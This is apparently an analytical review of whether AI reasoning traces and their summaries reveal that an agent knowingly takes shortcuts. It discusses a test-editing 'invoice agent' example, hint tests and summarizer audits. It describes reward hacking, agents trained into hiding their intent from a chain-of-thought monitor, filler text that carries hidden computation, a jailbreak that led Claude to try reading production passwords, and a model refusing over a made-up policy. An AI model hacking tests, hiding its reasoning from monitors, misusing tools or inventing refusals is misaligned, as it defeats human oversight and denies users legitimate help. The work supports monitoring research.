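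These results strongly support a narrower version of the first premise. If a developer penalizes a model for writing about cheating, the model can learn to cheat without writing about it. The results don't establish that any training on the trace makes it worthless. Early in training, the penalized agent cheated no more than the other agent and solved more tasks. OpenAI noticed when this changed only because it had designed tasks on which it could check for cheating, and it worried that it might miss the change in ordinary training. The study also didn't test milder interventions, such as training a trace to sound friendlier.

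The experiment also made hiding easier than it would usually be. The monitor could not see the agent's actions. If it could, it would have had a good chance of detecting the deleted check. The cheats were simple enough to carry out without much written reasoning, and Baker and colleagues expected complicated ones to be harder to hide.

OpenAI says these agents "hide their intent", which suggests that the agent still represents the edit as cheating but leaves this out of the text. The results fit that reading, but they also fit another. Because training rewarded runs with no incriminating sentences, it may have produced an agent that edits tests without any such thought. The trace can't show whether the agent recognized the edit as cheating, because training removed the sentences that would have distinguished the two cases.

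#### What later work has added

Later research suggests that models are not yet good at disguising their reasoning traces unless training pushes them to. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a 2026 study by OpenAI and several universities that asked 13 reasoning models to solve problems while controlling how they reasoned, for example by avoiding certain words. The models followed these instructions in only 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?*, Zolkowski, Xing and colleagues (2025) used prompts to push models to conceal their reasoning. Some completed harmful tasks without detection, but the models concealed less in their traces than in the reasoning they wrote in their answers on request. Both findings suggest that traces are worth protecting from training that would teach models to disguise them.

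Other work suggests that hiding the trace from the public will not be enough. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models answer without a reasoning trace, but put meaningless filler text, such as a fixed list of animal names, before the answer. The filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on simple tasks like multiplication. It also let Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic rule without doing worse on its main task. Because the filler was the same for every question, a monitor reading it would learn nothing about what the model was computing. The experiments were artificial, and Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that filler would fool a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

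OpenAI has found a similar drift in its own products. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers studied the models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. The researchers attributed this to the models' design, training methods and growing ability, and to the wish to save computation. None of these causes depends on the public reading the trace, so hiding it does not remove them.

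#### Whether an audience would spoil the trace

The second premise is a prediction about companies and has been tested less. Baker and colleagues point out in its support that text shown to users has to comply with usage policies, which gives a developer a reason to train the trace until it complies. They suggest showing users a summary written by a separate model, so that the trace itself doesn't have to comply.

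Hiding the raw trace may not keep user preferences from influencing it. If users compare two answers, each with a summary of its reasoning, and the developer trains on their preferences, a summary that mentions editing a test will lose to one that doesn't. The model will learn from that choice even though nobody saw the raw trace. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility. They also note that training the answers to be acceptable might affect the trace, because the same network writes both. A developer who takes the honesty argument seriously would therefore need to hide the trace and keep user ratings of summaries out of training.

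Anthropic's experience with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the closest thing to a test. In 2025 Anthropic gave three reasons for showing the model's raw thinking. Users could check answers more easily. Contradictions between what a model thinks and what it tells people had already helped Anthropic's researchers find signs of deception. Many people also found the thinking fascinating. Anthropic listed drawbacks too, including a version of the honesty argument, which it called much more speculative than its worry about misuse. If a model learned during training that its thoughts would be shown, it might start to think in less predictable ways or deliberately hide some thoughts.

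Anthropic released the trace without polishing it first, so showing a trace does not by itself force a developer to train it. But Anthropic did this for only about three months before switching to summaries with Claude 4. A supporter of OpenAI's argument could say that a company with an unpolished public trace eventually has to polish it or hide it, and that Anthropic hid it. The timing fits that account, but it fits equally well with a critic's possible reply that Anthropic was protecting its models from copying.

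Another drawback on Anthropic's list also weakens the argument. Anthropic's research suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they never mention in their thinking, so the company did not think that monitoring the thinking could support strong claims about safety. If so, even an untrained trace is an incomplete record, and hiding it protects something less valuable than OpenAI hoped in 2024, when it added the condition "assuming it is faithful and legible". The trace can still be useful, as the 95% figure shows, when the monitor is looking for open statements of intent.

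OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, whose raw traces are readable, are a partial counterexample. OpenAI warns against showing those traces to end users, which makes sense only if it expected them to contain material unsuitable for a product. It was therefore able to release unpolished reasoning to the public and leave others to decide what their customers see. The comparison with its flagship models is imperfect, since a company that publishes a model's weights cannot hide the traces, and software developers are a more forgiving audience than ChatGPT users.

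Hiding the trace also prevents outsiders from checking whether the developer has in fact refrained from training it to look acceptable. A researcher looking for such training would want to know whether admissions of cheating had become rarer from one model to the next while the cheating itself had not, and that requires the raw traces of both models. Baker and colleagues warn that it is difficult to tell when a trace no longer reflects the model's actual reasoning, so outside access would not guarantee detection, but without it the public has to rely on the developer's word.

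In this argument, the pressure comes from a mass audience of customers and from journalists. A few dozen researchers would add little to it, though one of them might publish an embarrassing passage. OpenAI has published embarrassing passages itself, including the "Let's hack" traces, and did not conclude that it should train them away. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge a slight pressure from inside the company, because their team repaired the training tasks on which the monitor caught cheating, and over time this could favour whatever cheating the monitor missed. If that risk is acceptable for the developer's own staff, it's hard to see why it would be more dangerous to let a selected outsider read finished traces, which no longer influence training.

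### Whether the commercial reason was the real one

Many readers of the o1 announcement noticed that OpenAI included "competitive advantage" among its reasons for withholding the raw reasoning. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted this as a wish to stop other companies from training on reasoning that OpenAI had paid to develop. He accepted that there was also a safety reason but called the decision a big step backwards for people who build software on these models and need to see how a prompt led to a result. In online discussions at the time, some people suspected that the monitoring argument was mostly a pretext for the commercial one.

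OpenAI's later conduct gives them some support. When its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, promised in early 2025 to show more of the reasoning, the only drawback he mentioned was that showing all of it "leads to competitive distillation". Since then, the company's technical work has concentrated on preventing extraction. In its own automated tests, the success rate of attacks that try to recover reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra, with its original safeguards, to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

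But the honesty argument does not depend on OpenAI's motives, and OpenAI's researchers did substantial work to test it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that showing only summaries probably also makes a model harder to distill, but say that obfuscation is their main concern. A company can have both reasons, and they support the same choice in most decisions about what to show the public.

Competition and monitoring give developers conflicting reasons about how the models themselves should reason. Baherwani and colleagues point out that reasoning that never appears in the text is resistant to distillation, since there is nothing to copy. It is also cheaper to run. A developer that cared only about competition would have good reason to move its models in that direction, while one that cared about monitoring would resist. To keep its models' reasoning readable, a developer might have to release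 slightly weaker models or pay more to run them, which Baker and colleagues call a "monitorability tax". An outsider who can't see the traces has no direct way to tell whether a developer is making this tradeoff.

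## What a summary can and cannot show about recognition

Most outsiders who study a closed model's reasoning have only summaries of it. Suppose the invoice agent's summary includes the words "the user wants the bug fixed". Whether those words show recognition depends on what the summarizing model did to the raw trace, and so does whether their absence would suggest that the edit was innocent. Developers have published little about this step.

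### How a developer makes a summary

A second model reads the reasoning model's raw trace, along with instructions from the developer, and writes a shorter text. In deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports, the second model is o3-mini with a custom prompt, according to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*. A developer can also train the second model to summarize, as OpenAI did for o1.

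Anthropic promises that its summaries preserve "the key ideas" of the reasoning, but which ideas are key depends on the reader. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary keeps the whole calculation, so a reader checking the arithmetic loses nothing. In the invoice run, the corresponding steps are that the loop skips an item and the total comes to 30. The remark about what the user wants isn't one of those steps, so a competent summarizer could leave it out as unimportant.

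Research on summarizing a model's reasoning often has a similar aim. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) replaced a model's long reasoning with summaries and compared them with a control that kept only the most recent text word for word. The learned summaries did well, apparently because they preserved what the model needed to continue. An agent doesn't need a record of its misgivings to finish editing a test, so a summary could do well in such a comparison even if it left them out.

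Anthropic also says that its summaries add little delay and can be streamed. This suggests that the summarizer summarizes the trace in pieces, before the reasoning has finished. If so, it may describe the invoice agent's first look at the test as routine debugging and be unable to revise that description when the agent later decides on the shortcut.

Summaries of the older Claude models' reasoning begin with fuller text, so a remark's position also affects whether it is shown. If an agent restates the user's request at the start, those words are more likely to appear in the summary than if it recalls the request just before editing the test. The explicit trace mentions the user's wish at the end.

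The summarizer can also change. In October 2025 Anthropic warned that "summarization behavior is subject to change". In its current examples, the response identifies the reasoning model but not the summarizer, so a user would have to notice a new summarizer, or new instructions to the old one, from the summary text. OpenAI's summaries differ by model. According to its guide, as quoted in JD42's developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, its computer-use model supports a "concise" summarizer while o4-mini supports a "detailed" one.

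### Four ways to alter the record

A summary can omit the agent's recognition, soften it, or add recognition that was never there, and a policy filter can remove it. The summaries in this table are invented.

| Change | Raw trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Explicit trace | "The function returns 30 where the test expects 45. I'm updating the expected total and rerunning the tests." |
| Softening | Explicit trace | "Rewriting the loop could affect discounts, so I'm taking the safer route and bringing the test into line with the function." |
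| Adding | Silent trace | "The user wants the function repaired, but changing the expected value will get the tests to pass." |
| Filtering | Explicit trace, with "I'll hack the test" as its last sentence | "I found out why the test fails and chose a way forward." |

Dropping is probably the most common, since a summary has to leave something out. In the explicit trace, the user's wish is stated in seven words, "The user wants the bug fixed, but". In a long run, those words might be among thousands about file paths and discount rules. If the summary drops them, it fits the silent trace as well as the explicit one.

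A softened summary covers the same subject but describes it more mildly. The agent in the second row still weighs the loop against the test, but its reason is now caution, and a reader would probably code the run as a judgment call. This matters for Ozer and Nti's distinction between noticing that a test conflicts with the specification and calling one's own approach a cheat. If a summarizer turned "cheat" into "workaround", agents would seem to notice the conflict as often as before but admit cheating less often.

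A summarizer can add recognition that was absent from the original reasoning, because it is also a language model and can fill a gap with a likely motive. If the reasoning shows that a test failed and the agent changed the test, the summary may add that the agent knew it was taking a shortcut. The summarizer might also join two real sentences wrongly. Suppose the agent writes that it could change the test but the user wants the function repaired. It then reads the specification, mistakes the last item for a deposit, and concludes in good faith that the test is wrong. A summary that kept the user's wish and the edit but left out the deposit would make this honest mistake look like a knowing violation of the user's wish.

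Text that looks like reasoning may not come from the trace at all. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer describes having a second model write "fake" reasoning for the product to display when the summary is empty. A researcher who studies an agent through someone else's product could be reading text like that.

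Filtering differs from dropping because the developer intends it. OpenAI has used summarizers that remove unsafe content, and a filter built to catch help with cyberattacks might react to the word "hack" in the fourth row. If the agent had named the customer and written that she needs correct totals for her tax return, a privacy filter might remove that sentence, which showed what the agent knew about the user's purpose.

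A developer can filter reasoning in a way that shows readers something was withheld. In an August 2025 edition of its documentation, Anthropic described encrypting some or all of a reasoning block and returning the encrypted part as a separate block labeled `redacted_thinking`. The reader can't see the encrypted text but knows that something is missing and can exclude the run, whereas a summary with the same passage removed looks complete.

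### Summaries that come back empty

A requested summary is sometimes empty. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, used three prompts to ask GPT-5.4 to forecast decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The first gave the model little guidance, the second gave it an expert's step-by-step method, and the third had it work out a method from the court's official guide. The summary was empty in 50% of cases with the first prompt, 20% with the second and 7% with the third.

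| Prompt | Empty summaries | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Little guidance | 50% | 1,709 |
| Expert's method | 20% | 2,016 |
| Official guide | 7% | 3,550 |

Summaries were missing least often when the model reasoned most, though even on the first prompt it used more tokens for reasoning than for its answer. The third prompt's higher total came partly from a higher effort setting. Raina and colleagues did not grade the summaries because a summary is "at most a compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" of the reasoning.

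The prompt can therefore change how much an outsider sees without changing how the model regards its task. Suppose a researcher tests the invoice agent with a short prompt and a detailed one, and admissions appear twice as often with the detailed prompt. The detailed prompt may have led the agent to recognize more, or it may have caused more of the agent's summaries to be returned.

Developers in the OpenAI forum thread reported worse results. One had asked for detailed summaries from o3 and got none more than 90% of the time. In the example he posted, o3 used 512 reasoning tokens, called a function and returned an empty summary. Another developer said summaries arrived 25% of the time. Someone replying on OpenAI's behalf attributed the problem to a change in the model's behaviour, which OpenAI had since reversed, and said the problem was most common in long conversations and when the model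 called tools before giving its final answer. Some users replied that the problem persisted, and one later reported it on GPT-5. Another got summaries about half the time on GPT-5 after changing a setting.

If summaries tend to be missing before tool calls, a study of unintended actions will lack them where it needs them. The invoice agent edits the test by calling a tool, and whatever it thought about the user's wish probably comes just before that call. An empty summary there shouldn't be counted as one that omits recognition, since it reports none of the agent's reasoning. Researchers should report such runs separately and shouldn't assume that the remaining runs are typical. If short reasoning is more likely to produce no summary, the runs with summaries will be those in which the agent reasoned longest and was perhaps most likely to consider the user.

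### What audits and comparisons have measured

An outsider needs two rates to interpret a summary. The retention rate is the probability that a statement in the raw trace also appears in the summary. The addition rate is the probability that the summary contains a statement of recognition when the raw trace does not. A developer could estimate both from several hundred runs in which an agent broke a rule. One group of readers would code the raw traces, another would code the summaries, and the developer would compare the results.

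OpenAI's published audit instead checked summaries for disallowed content and improperly repeated training data. In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reports that it trained the summarizer not to produce disallowed content, then gave o1-preview a standard set of harmful requests. In 0.06% of completions, the summary contained disallowed content when the answer did not. OpenAI found no cases of summaries improperly repeating training data. The o1 models shared one summarizer, so OpenAI applied the results to all of them. In the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, OpenAI reports that the next generation's summarizer scored 0.95 for compliance with policy.

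The audit behind the 0.06% figure compared the summary with the answer, so the disallowed content could have come from the raw trace, and the figure doesn't show how often the summarizer adds content. The audit also counted only content that broke OpenAI's rules, so it would have missed an invented sentence about the user's wishes. It didn't measure how much of the trace the summary keeps, either. A summarizer that deleted every admission of cheating would have scored just as well, and training it to avoid disallowed content may make such deletions slightly more likely.

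The same system card contains a count that could have supported a better audit. OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for deception in 102,443 of o1-preview's responses to synthetic ChatGPT prompts, reading the raw traces as well as the answers. It flagged 180 responses, or 0.17%. In 43 of them, the model had invented information and the trace contained evidence that it knew, mostly when a user asked for references that the model couldn't look up. OpenAI could have summarized each of those 43 traces and counted how many summaries still showed that the model knew. The card doesn't report such a count, which would have been a small but direct measurement of how often summaries keep this evidence.

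The nearest published figure is for answers rather than summaries. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models questions with misleading hints and compared their raw traces with the answers they showed the user. When the trace acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer omitted this 55.4% of the time. For two models, Step-3.5-Flash and gpt-oss-120b, the rate was above 90%, though some of Step-3.5-Flash's answers were cut off. A developer's summarizer should do better, since its job is to report the reasoning, while a model's answer only has to answer the question. Still, the result shows that answers can omit most of these acknowledgments when nobody has asked for them.

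Compression need not destroy the evidence, however. *OwlSight* (2026) describes a monitor for reasoning traces and tests it on traces that were shortened but kept the answer and the key logical steps. The monitor did only moderately worse overall, and its score in the hallucination category went from 89.14 to 88.95 out of 100. It scored 90.07 in that category when the traces kept their meaning but gave weaker cues, which resembles softening. But the shortening was designed to preserve what mattered to the argument, so it could still remove a remark that played no part in it.

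Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, compared developers' summaries with the hidden reasoning behind them and found that the reasoning was more detailed.

None of this gives a retention rate or an addition rate for statements about unintended actions. Developers could publish both without releasing any traces, but nobody has pressed them to. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends five indicators for developers to report, including how faithful traces are and how much they improve monitoring, but none covers summaries. It also notes that third parties can't reproduce a developer's scores without the traces, and the same would be true of a published retention rate.

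### What a mention is worth, and what silence is worth

The calculation that follows is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. It needs four quantities:

- *r* is the share of runs in which the agent recognizes that its action is unintended.
- *v* is the probability that the raw trace states this when the agent recognizes it.
- *k* is the retention rate.
- *a* is the addition rate.

It assumes for now that a raw trace never contains a false claim of recognition, that *k* and *a* are the same in every run, and that readers make no coding errors.

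If the summarizer never adds anything (*a* = 0), the share of summaries that mention recognition is *r* × *v* × *k*. Suppose a researcher runs the invoice task 1,000 times, the agent edits the test each time, and 200 summaries mention that the user wanted the function repaired. All of the following would produce that 20%:

| *r* | *v* | *k* | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | The agent seldom recognizes the problem, and the summaries show every case. |
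| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | The agent always recognizes it but seldom writes it down. |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | The agent always recognizes it and writes it down, and the summarizer drops four out of five. |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The agent usually recognizes it, and half the evidence is lost at each of the two steps. |

An agent that rarely recognized the problem would call for a different response from one that always did, and summaries alone can't show which kind of agent it was. The mention rate does set a minimum for the recognition rate, because *v* and *k* can't exceed 1. A 20% mention rate means the agent recognized the problem in at least 20% of runs, apart from sampling error.

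That minimum holds only if *a* is zero. The mention rate is *rvk* + (1 − *rv*)*a*, where the second term is the share of runs whose summary adds a statement that wasn't in the trace. If *a* is 0.1, a mention rate of 20% shows only that recognition occurred in at least about 11% of runs. If *a* is 0.2, the same rate could occur even if the agent never recognized anything.

#### Silence

Suppose the researcher has no idea whether the agent recognized the problem in a particular run and starts from a probability of 0.5. The agent verbalizes recognition 60% of the time (*v* = 0.6), and nothing is ever added. If the run produced no mention, the probability of recognition becomes

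*r*(1 − *vk*) / (1 − *rvk*).

With the raw trace, *k* is 1, and silence lowers the probability that the agent knew from 0.5 to 0.29. With a summary that retains 40% of such statements, silence lowers it only to 0.43, a drop about a third as large. If the developer shows nothing, *k* is 0 and the probability stays at 0.5. Even a silent raw trace leaves a substantial chance that the agent knew.

A retention rate of 0.4 can arise in several ways. The summarizer might return text every time and keep 40% of the admissions. Or it might return nothing half the time, as with the first prompt in the legal study, and keep 80% of the admissions when it does return text. In the second case, the researcher can learn more by separating the empty summaries from the rest. A summary that contains text but no admission would lower the probability of recognition to 0.34, while an empty summary would leave it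 at 0.5.

Running the task repeatedly helps, but a researcher who can't put a lower limit on the retention rate, *k*, can't conclude much from summaries that don't mention recognition, however many there are. If the agent recognizes the problem in half of all runs and verbalizes it in 60% of those, 30% of raw traces will mention it. Twenty raw traces in a row without a mention would then have less than a 0.1% chance of occurring, so they would be good evidence against that level of recognition. With *k* = 0.4, only 12% of summaries will mention it, and twenty in a row without a mention would happen about 8% of the time. It would take about 56 such summaries to provide evidence as strong as the twenty raw traces. But if *k* were actually 0.05, 56 summaries in a row without a mention would happen about 43% of the time.

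#### Mentions

A mention is stronger evidence of recognition. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, here the probability of a mention if the agent recognized the problem divided by the probability of a mention if it didn't. If the agent recognized the problem, a mention can come from a retained statement or from an addition, so the probability is *vk* + (1 − *v*)*a*. If it didn't, a mention can only be an addition, so the probability is *a*.

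With *v* = 0.6, *k* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.02, the ratio is 0.248 / 0.02, or 12.4, and a mention would raise the researcher's probability from 0.5 to about 0.93. With *a* = 0.10, the ratio falls to 2.8 and the probability rises only to about 0.74. The summarizer keeps the same share of real admissions in both cases, but the evidence is weaker in the second because it invents an admission in one of every ten runs that contain none, rather than one in fifty.

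A mention in a summary is usable evidence if summarizers rarely add content that wasn't in the reasoning. Such additions are probably rare on ordinary questions, where nothing has gone wrong that would prompt a summarizer to mention the user's disappointment. But the relevant rate is the one among runs in which the agent edited a test, because the edit itself can prompt the summarizer to supply a motive. An audit on ordinary questions would not measure that rate.

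Searching for something uncommon in a large collection of summaries is harder. Suppose someone outside OpenAI had searched the summaries of all 102,443 o1-preview responses for admissions that the model had knowingly made something up, and the summarizer had falsely added one to 1 in every 1,000 summaries. There would have been about 100 false admissions and, if OpenAI's flags were correct, at most 43 genuine ones. The invoice study avoids this problem because the researcher starts with runs in which the agent has already changed the test, and recognition is far more common among those.

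#### When the raw trace is wrong

The calculation so far treats a statement of recognition in the raw trace as proof. But an agent might not write that the user wanted the function repaired until after the edit, while drafting its final report. That statement would show what the agent represented at the end, whereas recognition means what it represented when it acted. A careful coder with the raw trace could check whether the statement came before the edit, but a summary may not preserve that order.

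A trace can also be wrong about what the developer wants. Of the 180 responses that OpenAI flagged, 91 involved a policy that the model had made up. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model refused to help with a study plan for a university application because it decided that this would be a kind of academic doping. A researcher who counted every remark in the traces that something is not allowed would count made-up policies along with real ones.

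To allow for such errors, we can suppose that 5% of runs without recognition still contain a statement of it in the raw trace. A mention in a raw trace is then no longer proof and has a likelihood ratio of 12. The ratio for a mention in a summary drops from 12.4 to about 6.4 when *a* is 0.02, and from 2.8 to about 2.4 when *a* is 0.10. The estimates after silence barely change, since a silent raw trace lowers the probability to 0.30 instead of 0.29 and a silent summary still leaves it at about 0.44. Coding errors would have a similar effect, because a reader who mistakes an innocent sentence for an admission also creates a false claim of recognition, but at a later step.

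### Comparing one model with the next

Outsiders often ask about change, such as whether a newer model knowingly takes shortcuts less often than its predecessor. Suppose both models recognize the problem in half of all runs and say so in their reasoning in 60% of those. The developer has also replaced the summarizer, and the new one keeps 10% of these mentions where the old one kept 40%. The share of summaries that mention the problem then drops from 12% to 3%. To someone reading the summaries, this would look like a fourfold improvement in the model, although the drop came entirely from the change of summarizer.

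The mention rate can even fall when knowing violations become much more common. If the new model recognizes the problem in 80% of runs instead of 50%, while retention falls from 0.4 to 0.2, mentions decline from 12% to 9.6%.

Summaries can also change during a study of a single model. In a forum thread, JD42 reported that OpenAI had introduced "concise" summaries with GPT-5.2 and that requests for them began returning nothing on 27 March. JD42 switched to the detailed setting. A researcher who did the same halfway through an experiment would have concise summaries for the first runs, detailed ones for the rest, and perhaps none for some days.

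Newer models may also verbalize less. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's report, from the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". They also quote Google DeepMind, which described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", although the model's reasoning remains legible. These disclosures suggest that *v* can fall from one generation to the next, at least for some tasks. If GPT-6 Astra's summaries mentioned recognition less often than an older model's, an outsider could not tell whether the model recognized less, verbalized less, or had more of its verbalized recognition omitted by the summarizer. OpenAI has the raw traces, so it could distinguish a change in the model's writing from a change in the summarizer.

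Comparing mention rates within one model is safer than comparing them across model versions. If a researcher gives the same model two versions of the invoice task on the same day, with the same settings, the summarizer is probably the same for both. If it rarely adds mentions, its retention rate cancels out of the ratio between the two mention rates. For example, if mentions appear in 12% of summaries when the user asks for a repaired function and 6% when the user asks for passing tests, the model probably wrote about the user's wishes roughly twice as often in the first version. The retention rate could still differ if one version produced longer traces or more empty summaries, so the researcher should compare reasoning token counts and report the number of empty summaries for each version. Across model versions, the developer may have changed the summarizer too, so the retention rate may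 not cancel out. The same problem applies to comparing model versions on hint tests of faithfulness when researchers score the tests on summaries.

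## Which tests of faithful reasoning need the raw trace

Tests of whether a trace is faithful differ in the access they require. Some require only reading the trace. Others require changing it, by cutting it short or inserting new text. A few use only the model's answers, so anyone with an account can run them.

### The hint test

In a hint test, the researcher plants an influence on the model's answer and then checks whether the trace mentions it. It has four steps:

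1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B.
2. She asks it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. She keeps the case if the answer has switched to C. Nothing else changed, so the hint probably caused the switch.
4. She reads the trace from the second run and checks whether it acknowledges the professor's influence.

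The admission rate is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. If hints switch 200 answers and 50 of those traces acknowledge them, the rate is 25%. Only the count of acknowledgments requires the traces.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. They found admission rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than traces that acknowledged it. Anthropic showed everyone Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning, so an outsider could have repeated the test at the time, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it on Claude Opus 5.5.

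Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models from nine developers, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 300 questions from a general exam benchmark and 198 graduate-level science questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. In 10,276 cases, the model switched its answer to the option the hint favoured. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the traces for those answers. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

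The sixth hint only moved the favoured option into first place and rarely changed an answer, so the judge scored the other five. Young also scored those five with a second method, which searched the traces for telltale phrases such as "professor believes" and sent only the unmatched ones to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | What the model reads | Admission rate, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Admission rate, phrase search and panel |
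|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | Someone got the answer key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

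The two methods disagree most about the professor's opinion. Nearly every trace mentioned it, but Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on it, often decided that it didn't. A trace can repeat that a professor favours C and then argue for C from the chemistry, as though his opinion had played no part. A monitor looking for outside influence could still use such a trace, even though the trace misreports what drove the answer.

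Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier 39%. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model. The absolute numbers therefore depend heavily on the wording of the hint and the choice of judge.

Some of the unacknowledged switches may also have had causes other than the hint. Young asked each question once per condition, so a model that could answer either B or C might have switched to C for unrelated reasons. The test would count its trace as unfaithful, even though the trace was correct to leave out the hint. Repeating each question many times without the hint would show how often answers change anyway.

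An admission in a hint test also doesn't establish recognition. A model that credits the professor in its trace is reporting an influence, and the user may well have wanted it to consider the professor's opinion. The unethical hint comes closer because the answer key is described as stolen. But Young's version also tells the model to use the information, so a model that uses it could believe it is following instructions. The invoice agent's case is different because the user asked it to repair a function and it changed the test.

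Other reading tests plant nothing. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) has a judge model decide, from the trace and the final answer, whether the trace reflects the reasoning that led to that answer. The judge looks for signs such as contradictions or abrupt jumps. This method works on any trace, but it has no evidence beyond the text of what drove the answer, so a coherent trace that misstates the model's motive would probably pass.

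### Hint tests scored on summaries

On a closed model, a researcher can do the first three steps as Young did, because they use only the model's answers, but she has to do the last step on a summary. A low admission rate could then mean that the model seldom acknowledges hints or that the summarizer drops the acknowledgments. As in the earlier calculation with the retention rate, the measured rate is at best a minimum for the rate in the raw trace.

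Summarizers handle hints particularly badly. The chemistry is enough to explain the answer, so a summary is shorter and tidier without mentioning the professor. The summarizer therefore tends to leave out the same thing an unfaithful model would.

Comparing hints on one model does not solve the problem, because the retention rate may differ between hints. A policy filter could remove the words "unauthorized access" and keep a remark about an earlier conversation. The unethical hint would then have a lower acknowledgment rate in the summaries even if the model acknowledged it more often in the raw traces, as in Young's experiment.

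Scoring the final answers instead would be worse. Young searched traces and answers for the same keywords and found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so a researcher with only that model's answers would have concluded that it never acknowledged a hint. Keyword matching is crude, but its errors can't account for a gap of 93 points.

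### When the trace states a risk and the agent proceeds

One measure comes closer to measuring recognition than the hint test does. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as agents in regulated fields such as medicine and finance. The agents had mock tools that returned private data, and most of the requests were attempts to get them to misuse those tools. They defined a *risk-acknowledged departure* as a run in which the reasoning trace contains explicit language about risk but the agent attempts a forbidden tool call anyway.

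For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a trace in which the agent writes that the user would object to a changed test, then changes the test. That trace would count if the search matched its wording, but a trace that didn't mention the objection would not.

The measure needs a readable trace, so Cartagena and Teixeira could apply it only to DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treated it as exploratory because it searches for ten fixed word patterns and misses risk described in any other way. A separate keyword classifier with broader categories sorted all the runs that contained a forbidden call, and it placed 222 of Claude's 254 (87%) in a category for agents that acknowledge a risk and then act.

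In one of those runs, the request told Claude to play an "evil confidant" who ignores access controls. In its reasoning, Claude identified this as an attempt to bypass its guidelines and said it should not help. It then decided to use the tools and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission", and tried to read four production passwords and keys. The ten patterns would have missed this passage.

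It is harder to tell whether Claude recognized that the action was unintended than the 87% figure suggests. The user did want the passwords, so what matters is what the developer or the company that deployed the agent intended. Claude had represented the request as an attack, which is strong evidence that it knew the company would object to the role-play. But it also wrote that the tools had their own access controls, which would make reading a password acceptable if the system allowed it. Claude had recognized a risk but may have persuaded itself that the action was permitted.

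The measure has other weaknesses as evidence of recognition. Its definition does not require the remark about risk to come before the forbidden call or to concern that call, so a trace that warns about one database and then opens another would count. The broader classifier can also mistake a scenario's subject matter for a warning. It classified 629 of 636 unsafe runs in the legal scenarios as risk-acknowledging, and Cartagena and Teixeira note that ordinary legal words such as "privilege" may have triggered it.

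The Claude figures probably come from summaries as well. Cartagena and Teixeira used Anthropic's public interface, and Anthropic documents that Claude Sonnet 4.5 returns a summary, with the first lines more detailed than the rest. If the figures do come from summaries, the 222 runs are evidence that summarization often preserves remarks about risk, at least in short traces. The other 32 runs provide little evidence about what Claude recognized.

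Cartagena and Teixeira describe another approach from earlier work, in which a model judges its own actions in a separate pass. Models in that work judged their actions unethical in up to 93.5% of cases. This test needs no raw trace, but it measures what a model concludes when asked, not whether it recognized the problem while acting.

### Editing the trace

Reading a trace can't establish whether the model used it. A researcher who can edit the trace can test this by changing one sentence, letting the model continue, and checking whether the outcome changes. For the silent trace, the researcher could insert "The user wants the function repaired" before the agent edits the test, then run the agent many times with and without that sentence. If the agent stopped editing the test when the sentence was added, that thought was probably not guiding it before. If it still edited the test, it might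 have already recognized what the user wanted and edited the test anyway, or the added sentence might have had no effect on it.

#### Injected reasoning

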